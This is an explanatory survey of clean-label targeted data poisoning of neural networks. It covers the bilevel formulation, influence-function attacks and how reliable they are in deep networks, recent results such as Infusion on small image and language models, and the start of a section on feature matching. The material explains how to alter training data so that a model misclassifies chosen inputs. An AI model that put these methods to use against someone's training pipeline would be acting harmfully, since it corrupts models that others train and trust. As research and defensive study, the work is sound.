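# Clean-label targeted poisoning attacks on neural networks: the main methods and how they differ

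## What makes a poisoning attack targeted and clean-label

In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of a training set so that a model someone else trains on it makes mistakes the attacker planned. In a clean-label targeted poisoning attack, the changes are slight, each altered example keeps a label that a person would accept as correct, and the planned mistake is on a single input.

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of a bird as "dog". The attacker takes some ordinary photographs of dogs, alters their pixels so little that they still look like the same dogs, and leaves their labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures sorts animals about as well as it would have otherwise, except that it labels this one bird as a dog. The bird photograph is the target, and "dog" is the adversarial label. The original dog photographs are base images,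 and their altered copies are poisons. The victim is both the party that trains on these pictures and the resulting model. Nobody alters the target at any point.

### How a network learns from its training set

A neural network for classifying images is a function $F(x,\theta)$ that turns an image $x$ into a score for each class. Its behaviour depends on its parameters $\theta$, usually millions of numbers, which training has to set. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error on an example: the loss is small when the network gives the example's label a high score and large when it does not. The average over the training set is the training loss, and the victim reduces it by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

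$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $k$ counts the steps. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training runs through the whole set many times (one pass is an epoch). Each example contributes its own gradient to the steps that include it. The attacker can influence training only through these gradients. For example, changing the pixels of a dog photograph changes the gradient it contributes, and therefore how the parameters are updated.

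All the layers before a network's last one form its feature extractor. They turn an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that captures what the image shows better than the raw pixels do. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on InceptionV3, a standard image network whose feature vectors have 2,048 entries. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these vectors, so two images with nearby feature vectors usually get the same class, even if their pixels have little in common.

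Victims train in three ways, which differ in how well an attacker can predict the victim's features. In frozen-feature training, the victim downloads a pretrained feature extractor, keeps it fixed and trains only the last layer. An attacker with the same extractor can compute in advance where every image will lie in feature space, because training moves only the decision boundary. In fine-tuning, the victim also starts from pretrained weights but trains all layers, so the poisons can change the extractor itself. In training from scratch, every layer starts with random weights, so the victim's final features do not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons.

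The literature does not use these names consistently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, uses "fine-tuning" for training that leaves the feature extractor unchanged, which is frozen-feature training as defined above. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for a network that starts from pretrained weights and trains for only ten more epochs, although the term sounds like training from scratch. A reader who takes either term at face value will think an attack worked in a harder setting than it did.

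### One input, chosen in advance

An attack is targeted when it aims to cause a particular wrong answer on a particular input. Cinà and colleagues separate whether the attacker cares which input is misclassified from whether the attacker cares which wrong class it receives. Clean-label targeted attacks normally fix both the input and the wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues counted a trial as a success only when the poisoned network gave the target the label of the base images, so classifying a bird as a frog would have been a failure unless the base images were frogs.

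A targeted attack should also leave the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged. In the InceptionV3 experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, a network trained to distinguish dogs from fish scored 99.5% on its test images without poisons, and the poisons lowered its accuracy by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. A victim who checks a model by its accuracy on held-out images would see nothing wrong.

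"Targeted" is also narrower than it sounds, because the attack targets one image file rather than the object it shows. Cinà and colleagues object that researchers typically compute and test an attack on the same image, which inflates the success rate and gives no assurance that the attack will work on slight variations of that image. If the target is a photograph of a bird, the model might well still classify a second photograph of the same bird, taken in different light, as "bird". The objection matters most when a camera takes the picture at the moment of use, and much less when the attacker knows the exact file that the system will receive.

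This attack differs from an evasion attack, which leaves the training set untouched. In an evasion attack, the attacker waits until the model is trained and then alters the bird photograph until the model misclassifies it. That requires control over the input at the time of use, which many attackers lack. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's e-mail but cannot edit what the competitor sends.

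In a trigger backdoor attack, the attacker must alter both training and test images. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training photographs so that the network learns to associate the pattern with "dog", and later adds the same pattern to any bird photograph that should pass as a dog. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses the distinction between attacks on training alone and attacks on both training and testing as one of the main divisions in its survey. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out an advantage of the trigger, which is that it works on images the attacker had not seen when making the poisons.

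An indiscriminate poisoning attack tries to make the classifier do badly on all classes, so the damage shows up in any accuracy test. Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which changes to 3% of a training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences.

Label flipping changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. For the bird, the most direct version is to add the target photograph to the training set with the label "dog". A deep network can fit almost any training data, so it will learn this example too. The attack is targeted but not clean-label, because anyone who looks at the entry can see that the label is wrong.

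Very few label flips can also be enough to make a model misclassify a target that is not in the training set. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers, which have no feature extractor and separate the classes directly with a flat boundary. On a set of several thousand handwritten digits, they found a "0" that such a classifier could read as "4" after two training labels were changed. They measured the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits the altered labels and misreads the target. A given victim's training might not produce that classifier, but the example shows that a targeted attack need not be clean-label.

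Being clean-label and being targeted are independent properties, so an attack can also be clean-label without being targeted. Cinà and colleagues describe indiscriminate attacks in which the attacker imperceptibly perturbs nearly every training image and keeps its correct label, so that models trained on the set perform badly.

### When a label counts as clean

Researchers have defined "clean-label" in two ways that usually cover the same attacks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for attacks that alter inputs and keep the original labels. Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the term for these attacks, use a stricter definition, which requires the poisons to appear correctly labelled to an expert observer. An attacker who replaced every pixel of a dog photograph with a picture of a bird and kept the label "dog" would satisfy the first definition,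 but the result would be a mislabelled bird, which the term is supposed to exclude.

Asking people about every poison is slow, so most work on images relies on a perturbation bound, which limits the change to any pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$ on the scale from 0 to 255. Geiping and colleagues give $\varepsilon \le 16$ as typical, about 6% of the scale, and treat the bound as what keeps the label clean, on the reasoning that a person who can hardly see the change will not change the label. This is plausible for photographs, but the bound guarantees only that the picture has changed little, not that the original label was right.

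That gap matters when the base image is ambiguous. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test, contain objects of several classes but carry only one label. Shafahi and colleagues saw that an attacker could exploit this, for instance with a picture of a frog that has an aeroplane in the sky behind it. The poison passes the expert-observer test because "frog" is a correct label. But if the target is an aeroplane, the picture also plainly shows the target under the adversarial label "frog", which achieves most of what label flipping does.

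A faint overlay of the target on the base image is even harder to classify, because it can look clean to a person and still exceed the usual pixel bound. In some experiments in *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into their base images and counted the resulting poisons as clean-label. They judged that at 30% opacity the overlay is often hard to recognise in small pictures and that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still write "frog", while at 50% it becomes noticeable. A blend at 30% can change a pixel value by up to $0.3 \times 255 \approx 76$, nearly five times the usual bound of 16, so many of these poisons are not clean by that measure. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which shares two authors with *Poison Frogs!*, lists the overlay as a scheme that supervision easily detects and contrasts it with clean-label attacks.

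Text has no equivalent of the pixel bound. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which covers 65 papers, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) observe that inserting the single word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The small size of an edit therefore doesn't show that the label still fits. Attackers on text have used other proxies for human judgement, such as replacing words with synonyms or having a program rewrite the sentence, in the hope of preserving its meaning.

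Fendley and colleagues propose to stop treating the property as a yes-or-no matter and to measure it by what they call human label disagreement. A person labels each poison without seeing the attacker's label, and one then compares the two. Their printed formula adds up the cases in which the labels match, despite the name, and yields a count instead of a share. The quantity that the name describes would be

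$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} m_i$$

where $P$ is the number of poisons and $m_i$ is 1 if the human label of poison $i$ matches the label in the training set and 0 if it does not. A set of overlaid dog photographs that people call "dog" nine times out of ten would score 0.1. The ambiguous cases suggest one refinement. If people already disagree about a tenth of the untouched base images, a score of 0.1 for the poisons says nothing against the attacker, so the useful figure is the rise over the originals.

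Fendley and colleagues say they are the first to propose such a calculation, and they attribute the habit of treating "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property to the work of collecting human labels. Most published attacks are therefore called clean-label because they limit the changes to the data or use a particular method of rewriting it, not because anyone measured how people label the results.

The clean-label condition makes the attack harder. In one set of backdoor experiments that Fendley and colleagues report, poisons with false labels reached a 90% success rate at 0.145% of the training set, while clean-label poisons needed 1.5%, about ten times as many.

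### Budget and success rate

The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. According to Geiping and colleagues, it is usually below 1%, or 500 images in a training set of 50,000. They report success with 0.1% of the ImageNet training images and $\varepsilon = 8$.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the trained victim gives the target the adversarial label. Each trial involves choosing a target, computing the poisons, training a victim on the poisoned set and checking its prediction for that target. This takes little compute when the victim trains only its last layer, and Shafahi and colleagues could run 1,099 such trials. When they trained all layers, they ran 30 trials per setting, and in one setting the success rate was about 60%. With 30 trials, a 60% success rate has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points, so a ten-point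 gap between two attacks measured this way could easily be chance.

In research on triggers, the same phrase means the share of many triggered inputs that one poisoned model misclassifies, so a 90% rate there is not comparable to a 90% rate for a targeted attack.

### The problem the attacker would like to solve

With these pieces in place, the attacker's aim fits into one formula. Let the training set contain $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, of which the attacker may alter the first $P$, and write $\Delta_i$ for the change to image $i$. Let $x^t$ be the target and $y^{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial label. In the form that Geiping and colleagues give, reduced to a single target, the attacker wants

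$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes, in which no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta_i = 0$ for every image outside the budget. The expression on the right is the victim's training, which adjusts the parameters to make the training loss small on the poisoned set. The expression on the left is the adversarial loss, the loss on the bird photograph when "dog" counts as the right answer. The attacker looks for small changes to a few dog photographs such that a network trained on the poisoned set will have a low loss for calling this bird a dog. This is a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside the other.

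The formula does not require the poisoned model to behave normally on other inputs. The attacker relies on the small budget for that, since the remaining 99% or more of the examples still train the network to give correct answers. Muñoz-González and colleagues make normal behaviour an explicit goal by adding the loss on a set of clean images to the attacker's objective, in a formulation that Cinà and colleagues reproduce in their survey.

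To solve the problem by gradient descent, the attacker must know how the adversarial loss responds to each pixel of each poison. The pixels act on that loss only through the trained parameters $\theta(\Delta)$, and those parameters are the end of a long chain of steps. Write $J_k$ for the derivative of the parameters after step $k$ with respect to the perturbations. Differentiating the gradient-descent step from above gives

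$$J_{k+1} = (I - \alpha H_k)\,J_k - \alpha M_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_k$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters and $M_k$ the mixed derivatives with respect to parameters and pixels. The term with $M_k$ is the direct effect of the poisons on the current step. The term with $J_k$ carries forward their effect on all earlier steps, which have already moved the network to a different place. The chain has no shortcut in general, so an exact gradient means working back through every step to the first.

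The memory and computation required grow quickly. Training for a hundred epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes about 39,000 steps. For a network of ten million parameters, storing the parameters at each step takes around 1.6 terabytes, and recomputing them when needed saves memory but takes more time. All this yields one gradient, which is enough for one small update of the poisons. After that update, the training run that the attacker differentiated is out of date. Geiping and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the direct approach was intractable for deep networks. The attacker also does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the batches, so even a perfect solution would be for a different training run from the victim's.

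An attacker can avoid the chain if training ends exactly at a minimum of the training loss. The conditions that hold there determine how the minimum moves when the data change, whatever path training took to reach it. Attackers used this on simpler models such as support vector machines, classifiers whose training problem has an exact solution. But the calculation involves inverting the matrix of second derivatives, and Cinà and colleagues note that the time for this grows with the cube of the number of parameters and the memory with its square. For ten million parameters, the matrix has $10^{14}$ entries.

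Researchers have therefore replaced the exact problem with four more tractable rules for choosing the perturbations:

- Influence functions estimate, from the curvature of the training loss around an already trained model, how a small change to a training image would shift the loss on the target.
- Feature matching alters a base image until its feature vector lies close to that of the target.
- Unrolled training simulates a few steps of the victim's training on the poisons and differentiates through those steps only.
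- Gradient matching alters the poisons until the gradient they produce points in the same direction as the gradient of the adversarial loss.

Authors often call such attacks "optimisation-based", in either a broad or a narrow sense. The broad sense covers all four, since each has the attacker minimise or maximise some quantity over the pixels. Shafahi and colleagues use it for feature matching. The narrow sense covers only attacks that approximate the bilevel problem. Goldblum and colleagues reserve the heading "bilevel optimization" for methods that tackle that problem directly and regard the others as heuristics for it. Cinà and colleagues use both senses in the same survey. They first count feature matching among the perturbations that come from solving an optimisation problem, but later present feature collision, the usual name for feature matching, as an alternative to "optimized strategies".

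Even in the narrow sense of "bilevel", the three surveys don't fully agree on which attacks qualify. All three classify unrolled training and gradient matching as bilevel, but not feature matching. Goldblum and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues also include the attack based on influence functions, while Zhao and colleagues put it in a separate category, although they too describe it as an efficient way to approximate bilevel solutions.

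## Attacks guided by influence functions

The influence function began as a way of finding bad data. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), statisticians wanted to know how strongly a single outlier affects a linear regression, since one outlier can tilt a least-squares line arbitrarily far. Refitting the line with each point left out in turn took a lot of computation, so they looked for faster ways to predict the result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks, mainly to explain predictions by identifying the training images behind them. The paper also showed that an attacker can use the influence function to choose how to alter a training image. The function predicts how the image affects the loss on the target, so its derivative with respect to the image's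 pixels gives the alteration that would affect that loss most.

### From a training image to the loss on the target

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training image $i$ and $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ for the training loss. Suppose the victim's training ends exactly at a minimum $\hat\theta$, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now let image $i$ count slightly more than the others, by an extra weight $\epsilon$ (a weight in the loss, unrelated to the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$). The minimum moves to

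$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The gradient of the new objective must vanish at the new minimum:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the minimum has moved only a short distance $d = \theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$, and one can expand both gradients around the old minimum:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H d + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta)\, d \approx 0$$

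Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\hat\theta$. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. The last term is a product of two small quantities, so it is negligible next to the others. That leaves $Hd \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence function:

$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

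Deleting the image from the training set amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$. The formula therefore predicts, without any retraining, that the parameters would move by $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$.

The attacker cares about the parameters only because they determine the adversarial loss, $A(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta), y^{\text{adv}})$. By the chain rule, extra weight on image $i$ changes it at the rate

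$$\frac{dA}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla A(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

An attacker who cannot reweight images can still alter them. Replacing base image $x_i$ by $x_i + \delta$ means taking the weight $1/N$ away from the original and giving it to the altered copy, so the two gradients enter with opposite signs and only their difference matters. For a small $\delta$ that difference is approximately $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell_i]\,\delta$, where the bracket holds the derivatives of the image's gradient with respect to its pixels. The predicted change in the adversarial loss is then

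$$\Delta A \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla A(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell_i]\;\delta$$

The expression in front of $\delta$ is a vector of the rates at which the adversarial loss changes with each pixel. The attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss.

The chain of training steps in the bilevel problem reduces to the same expression once training has settled. The derivative of the parameters followed the rule $J_{k+1} = (I - \alpha H_k)J_k - \alpha M_k$. At a minimum that training no longer leaves, $J$ stops changing from step to step, so $J = (I - \alpha H)J - \alpha M$, which gives $J = -H^{-1}M$. This solution doesn't depend on the step size or on the path that training took to the minimum.

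### The resistance of the other data

On its own, image $i$ would push the parameters along its negative gradient. The factor $H^{-1}$ corrects this push for the rest of the training set. The Hessian $H$ measures how steeply the training loss rises in each direction away from the minimum. In a direction with curvature 1, the same push moves the minimum only a hundredth as far as in a direction with curvature 0.01, because the losses on the other images rise more quickly and counteract it. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

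Leaving the resistance out gives wrong answers even on an easy problem. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every 7 in the training set appears to help the classifier with a given test 7. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so any two images appear to point in broadly the same direction. With $H^{-1}$ in place, many of the training 7s turn out to be harmful: the classifier would do better on the test digit without them. (Without the Hessian, the formula reduces to the alignment between two gradients, which is close to the rule of gradient matching.)

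The Hessian $H$ of a deep network is far too large to invert, but the attacker needs only the vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla A$, which solves the equation $Hs = \nabla A$. Some methods solve such equations using only products of $H$ with trial vectors $v$, without computing $H$ itself. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move along $v$. Computing it for one training example takes about as long as computing that example's gradient.

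Koh and Liang used two such methods. Conjugate gradients, the first, looks for the vector that minimises $\frac{1}{2}s^\top H s - s^\top \nabla A$, a quantity that is smallest exactly where $Hs = \nabla A$. In principle it may need as many rounds as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each round still passes through the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large. The other method repeats the update

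$$s \leftarrow \nabla A + (I - H_j)\,s$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. If the loss is scaled suitably, the updates settle, on average, where $Hs = \nabla A$. On 55,000 handwritten digits Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 updates, which is fewer draws than there are digits. Once the attacker has $s$, the pixel gradient for any training image is $-\frac{1}{N}\nabla_x\big(s^\top \nabla_\theta \ell_i\big)$, an ordinary derivative that standard software computes automatically.

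### Dogs, fish and one altered photograph

Koh and Liang tested the attack on InceptionV3 with frozen features. They trained only the last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. This is the same as fitting a logistic regression to the network's feature vectors, so the training loss is convex, as the derivation of influence functions assumes.

The unpoisoned model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly, and the attacker targeted each of those 591 separately. In each round, the attacker computed the pixel gradient for a training photograph, moved every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raised the loss on the target's true label, and retrained the last layer. With two classes, raising that loss is the same as lowering the adversarial loss. The retraining matters because the formula holds only near the current minimum. After 100 rounds, altering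 one of the 1,800 training photographs flipped the prediction for 335 targets, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77% of the targets, and altering ten flipped all but one.

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while a network computes with real numbers. Koh and Liang allowed only changes that disappear when the image is rounded back to whole numbers. These changes stay below 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, where later work typically allows up to 16, and are too small to see. The restriction also makes the experiment less realistic as an attack. A poison saved as an ordinary 8-bit file would turn back into its base image, so the victim would have to accept training data in a more precise format.

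Koh and Liang compared the change made to each training image with the typical distance between a training image and the average image of its class. Measured in pixels, the change was under 1% of that distance, but in the network's feature space it was about as large. The frozen layers amplify the perturbation, and the attacker differentiates through all of them to find the pixel changes they amplify most. Koh and Liang concluded that a defender who inspects feature vectors might detect changes that a person can't see in the images.

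Koh and Liang also found that the attack shifts the training photograph in a direction of feature space along which the other training photographs hardly vary. Those photographs offer little resistance to weight changes along such a direction, so the last layer can fit the poison with almost no increase in loss on them, and its decision for the target changes as a result. The experimental setup favoured the attack because InceptionV3 has 2,048 features and there were only 1,800 training photographs. There must therefore be directions in which the training photographs do not vary at all and only regularisation (a penalty on large weights) constrains the classifier. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

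The third observation was that ambiguous or mislabelled photographs make the best base images. One training photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77%, compared with at least 90% for every other training photograph. In logistic regression the gradient of an example is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. This was 0.23 for the ambiguous photograph and at most 0.10 for the others, so that photograph had an unusually strong influence on the weights. Koh and Liang also used it to attack many targets at once. They took 30 pictures of the first author's dog in different poses and settings, then made one imperceptible change to the training photograph to raise the average loss over all 30. This flipped the model's predictions on 16 of them. The result partly answers the complaint that such attacks target only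 one image file, although Koh and Liang tested the attack on the same 30 pictures they had used to compute it.

Koh and Liang describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to earlier gradient-based attacks, beginning with one that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 against support vector machines. Those attacks were derived from the conditions that hold at the minimum of the training objective, without reference to influence, but they use the same gradient for continuous data such as pixels. However, Biggio and colleagues had to alter their training digits visibly. Koh and Liang probably avoided this because their feature extractor, InceptionV3, turns an invisible change in the pixels into a large change in the features, an amplification that a linear classifier working directly on pixels lacks.

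Koh and Liang believed they were the first to show that visually indistinguishable training images could subvert an otherwise accurate neural network. Shafahi and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate on the same task with feature matching, which doesn't require the Hessian.

### When every layer trains

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, that training has reached the minimum and that the change to the data is small. Frozen features nearly guarantee the first two assumptions, but both fail when all layers train. A deep network has many minima, and the formula applies only near the one where it is computed, while a victim who starts from other random weights will end up elsewhere. The loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the Hessian is then singular or indefinite and the formula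 is undefined. The predicted shift is infinite in a flat direction, because the loss does not resist movement there, and has the wrong sign in a direction of negative curvature.

The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang tested it on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For each of the 100 most influential training digits, they compared the predicted change in loss with the actual change after removing the digit and continuing training. The correlation was 0.86, which is encouraging but comes from a very small network.

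Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of check on larger models. For the test digit with the highest loss in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found a correlation of 0.95 for a network of about 2,600 parameters, 0.83 for one of 44,000 and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. To find out why, they trained very small networks on a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. Agreement still deteriorated as the networks became deeper or wider, with the rank correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.56 when the width increased from 8 to 50. It also depended heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction. The rank correlation was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it. Computing the Hessian exactly evidently doesn't make the method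 reliable, because much of the error comes from treating the loss as quadratic around the minimum.

Basu and colleagues' results are less uniform than their paper's title suggests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, most correlations for the highest-loss test image were above 0.6, and three of the deeper networks did better without weight decay than with it. Each of these figures comes from one test image and 40 training images. On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the benchmark itself was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million.

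In a 2020 survey of poisoning, Goldblum and colleagues wrote that influence functions do not effectively capture how modern deep networks depend on their data. In a 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still called influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge.

### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that influence estimates agree poorly with retraining but disputed what this means. They split the discrepancy into five parts. The first is the gap between retraining from random weights and retraining from the trained weights. The second comes from damping, which in effect penalises any movement away from the trained weights. The third arises because the original training stopped early, so retraining mostly shows the effect of training for longer. The other two are true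 approximation errors, from treating the response as linear and from solving the equation for $s$ only approximately. They found that these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts in most networks.

They then wrote down the problem that damped influence estimates do solve well, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the finished weights, converged or not, and a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on image $i$, it is

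$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_j\big(F(x_j,\theta),\,F(x_j,\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

The term $D_j$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's output on training image $j$ has moved from its earlier value. For the usual classification loss, minimizing $D_j$ amounts to training on the network's own earlier predictions instead of the labels. The model responds to the extra weight on image $i$ but otherwise keeps its predictions and stays near its old weights. This formulation uses a modified curvature matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which never has negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse.

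For each of several networks trained on MNIST digits, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
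| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.23 when there is no true relationship, so most of the entries in the first two columns are indistinguishable from zero. The numbers are lower than those of Basu and colleagues partly because that study looked at the most influential examples, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise. The result in the last column is still clear. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity, but not the one most users thought they were estimating.

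Later interpretability work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton version, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

Bae and colleagues list poisoning among the possible uses of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Someone explaining a model can choose which question the influence estimates should answer, but an attacker needs the victim's actual training to give the target the adversarial label. If the victim trains from scratch, the estimates are close to worthless (first column of the table). Training that continues briefly from weights the attacker knows is much closer to the PBRF, because a few steps cannot move the parameters far. Bae and colleagues make a similar point when they compare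 the damping penalty to gradient descent that stops after a limited number of steps.

The correlations are also only an indirect measure of how well an attack will work. They concern the removal of whole images, whereas the attacker needs a direction in which to change the pixels of an image already chosen, and Koh and Liang's procedure uses only the sign of each entry in that direction. An attacker who retrains after every step also gets a new estimate each time. Poor correlations are therefore a reason to doubt that the attack works on deep networks, but they do not prove that it fails.

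Poisons also act in groups, and the deletion test does not measure their combined effect. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20 known poisons, *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) found only two among the 190 training examples with the highest influence scores. When the researchers deleted poisons one at a time and retrained the model, many of the deletions had almost as little effect as deleting a correct example, presumably because the other 19 poisons were still there. Even a perfect estimate of each single deletion would therefore have missed those poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related training examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. *Delta-Influence*, a more recent paper on tracing poisons, finds that even state-of-the-art estimators still often fail to connect a model's abnormal behaviour to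 the poisons that caused it.

### Editing training data with newer estimates

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of influence-guided poisoning on networks with no frozen layers. It approximates the damped Gauss–Newton matrix layer by layer with EK-FAC, which represents each layer's curvature by much smaller matrices that are easy to invert.

Rosser and colleagues trained a small ResNet for ten epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each target and adversarial label, they used influence scores to select 100 training images, 0.2% of the set, and altered the pixels along the estimated gradient without changing the labels. They then trained for one more epoch on the altered set, starting from the weights saved after the ninth epoch. The probability of the adversarial label rose in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of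 trials in which the network ranked that label first rose from 10% to 37%.

The starting value is 10% because Rosser and colleagues paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, including the one the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 pairs, the attack flipped 547 predictions, a success rate of 30%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the influence estimates do contain information about a network in which every layer is trained. However, inserting 100 copies of the target with the adversarial label, which is label flipping, worked better than the influence-guided attack.

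When Rosser and colleagues resumed training from earlier checkpoints, the poisons' effect generally shrank, and it shrank further as the retraining approached a full ten epochs from scratch. They attribute this to the extra updates, which give the model time to recover from the poisons, and to higher-order effects that a linear estimate leaves out. The smaller effect is what one would expect from the analysis of Bae and colleagues. The poisons also transferred between the ResNet and a simpler convolutional network, though weakly and only for some pairs of classes.

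*Infusion* therefore changes the conclusion about deep networks in one case. An attacker can use influence estimates against a small image classifier whose layers are all being trained, provided that the victim trains only briefly from a late checkpoint that the attacker also has. The case for using them against a victim who trains from scratch remains weak, and Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would still work after a full training run.

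Their results on text are weaker still. They trained a language model of about eight million parameters on short children's stories and edited 100 stories so that the model would prefer one animal word where another belonged, such as "cat" in place of "bee". The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the preferred word changed at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. The edits replaced roughly a tenth of each story's tokens (words or parts of words) and were conspicuous. One altered story begins "Once upon a stern there one". In transformers trained on a simple cipher, when the model was already confident of the right answer, the attack raised the probability of the wrong answer but left it far below that of the right one.

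In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used larger language models, with one to seven billion parameters, to test the most direct prediction of influence functions: how removing or reweighting training examples changes a model. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on the model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then either deleted the top or bottom 2.5% or counted them twice, and retrained. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Replacing the answers in the same examples worked much better. It also worked better than replacing answers in randomly chosen examples, so the ranking does seem to find examples worth changing. But replacing an answer changes the label, so this result is of little use to a clean-label attacker.

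## Attacks that match the target in feature space

In a feature-matching attack, the attacker alters a base image until the feature extractor gives it almost the same feature vector as the target. The last layer works only with feature vectors, so if training teaches it to label the poison "dog", it will probably label the target "dog" as well. Unlike an attacker who uses influence functions, the attacker doesn't have to estimate how the victim's parameters will respond to the altered image, which depends on the curvature of the training loss.

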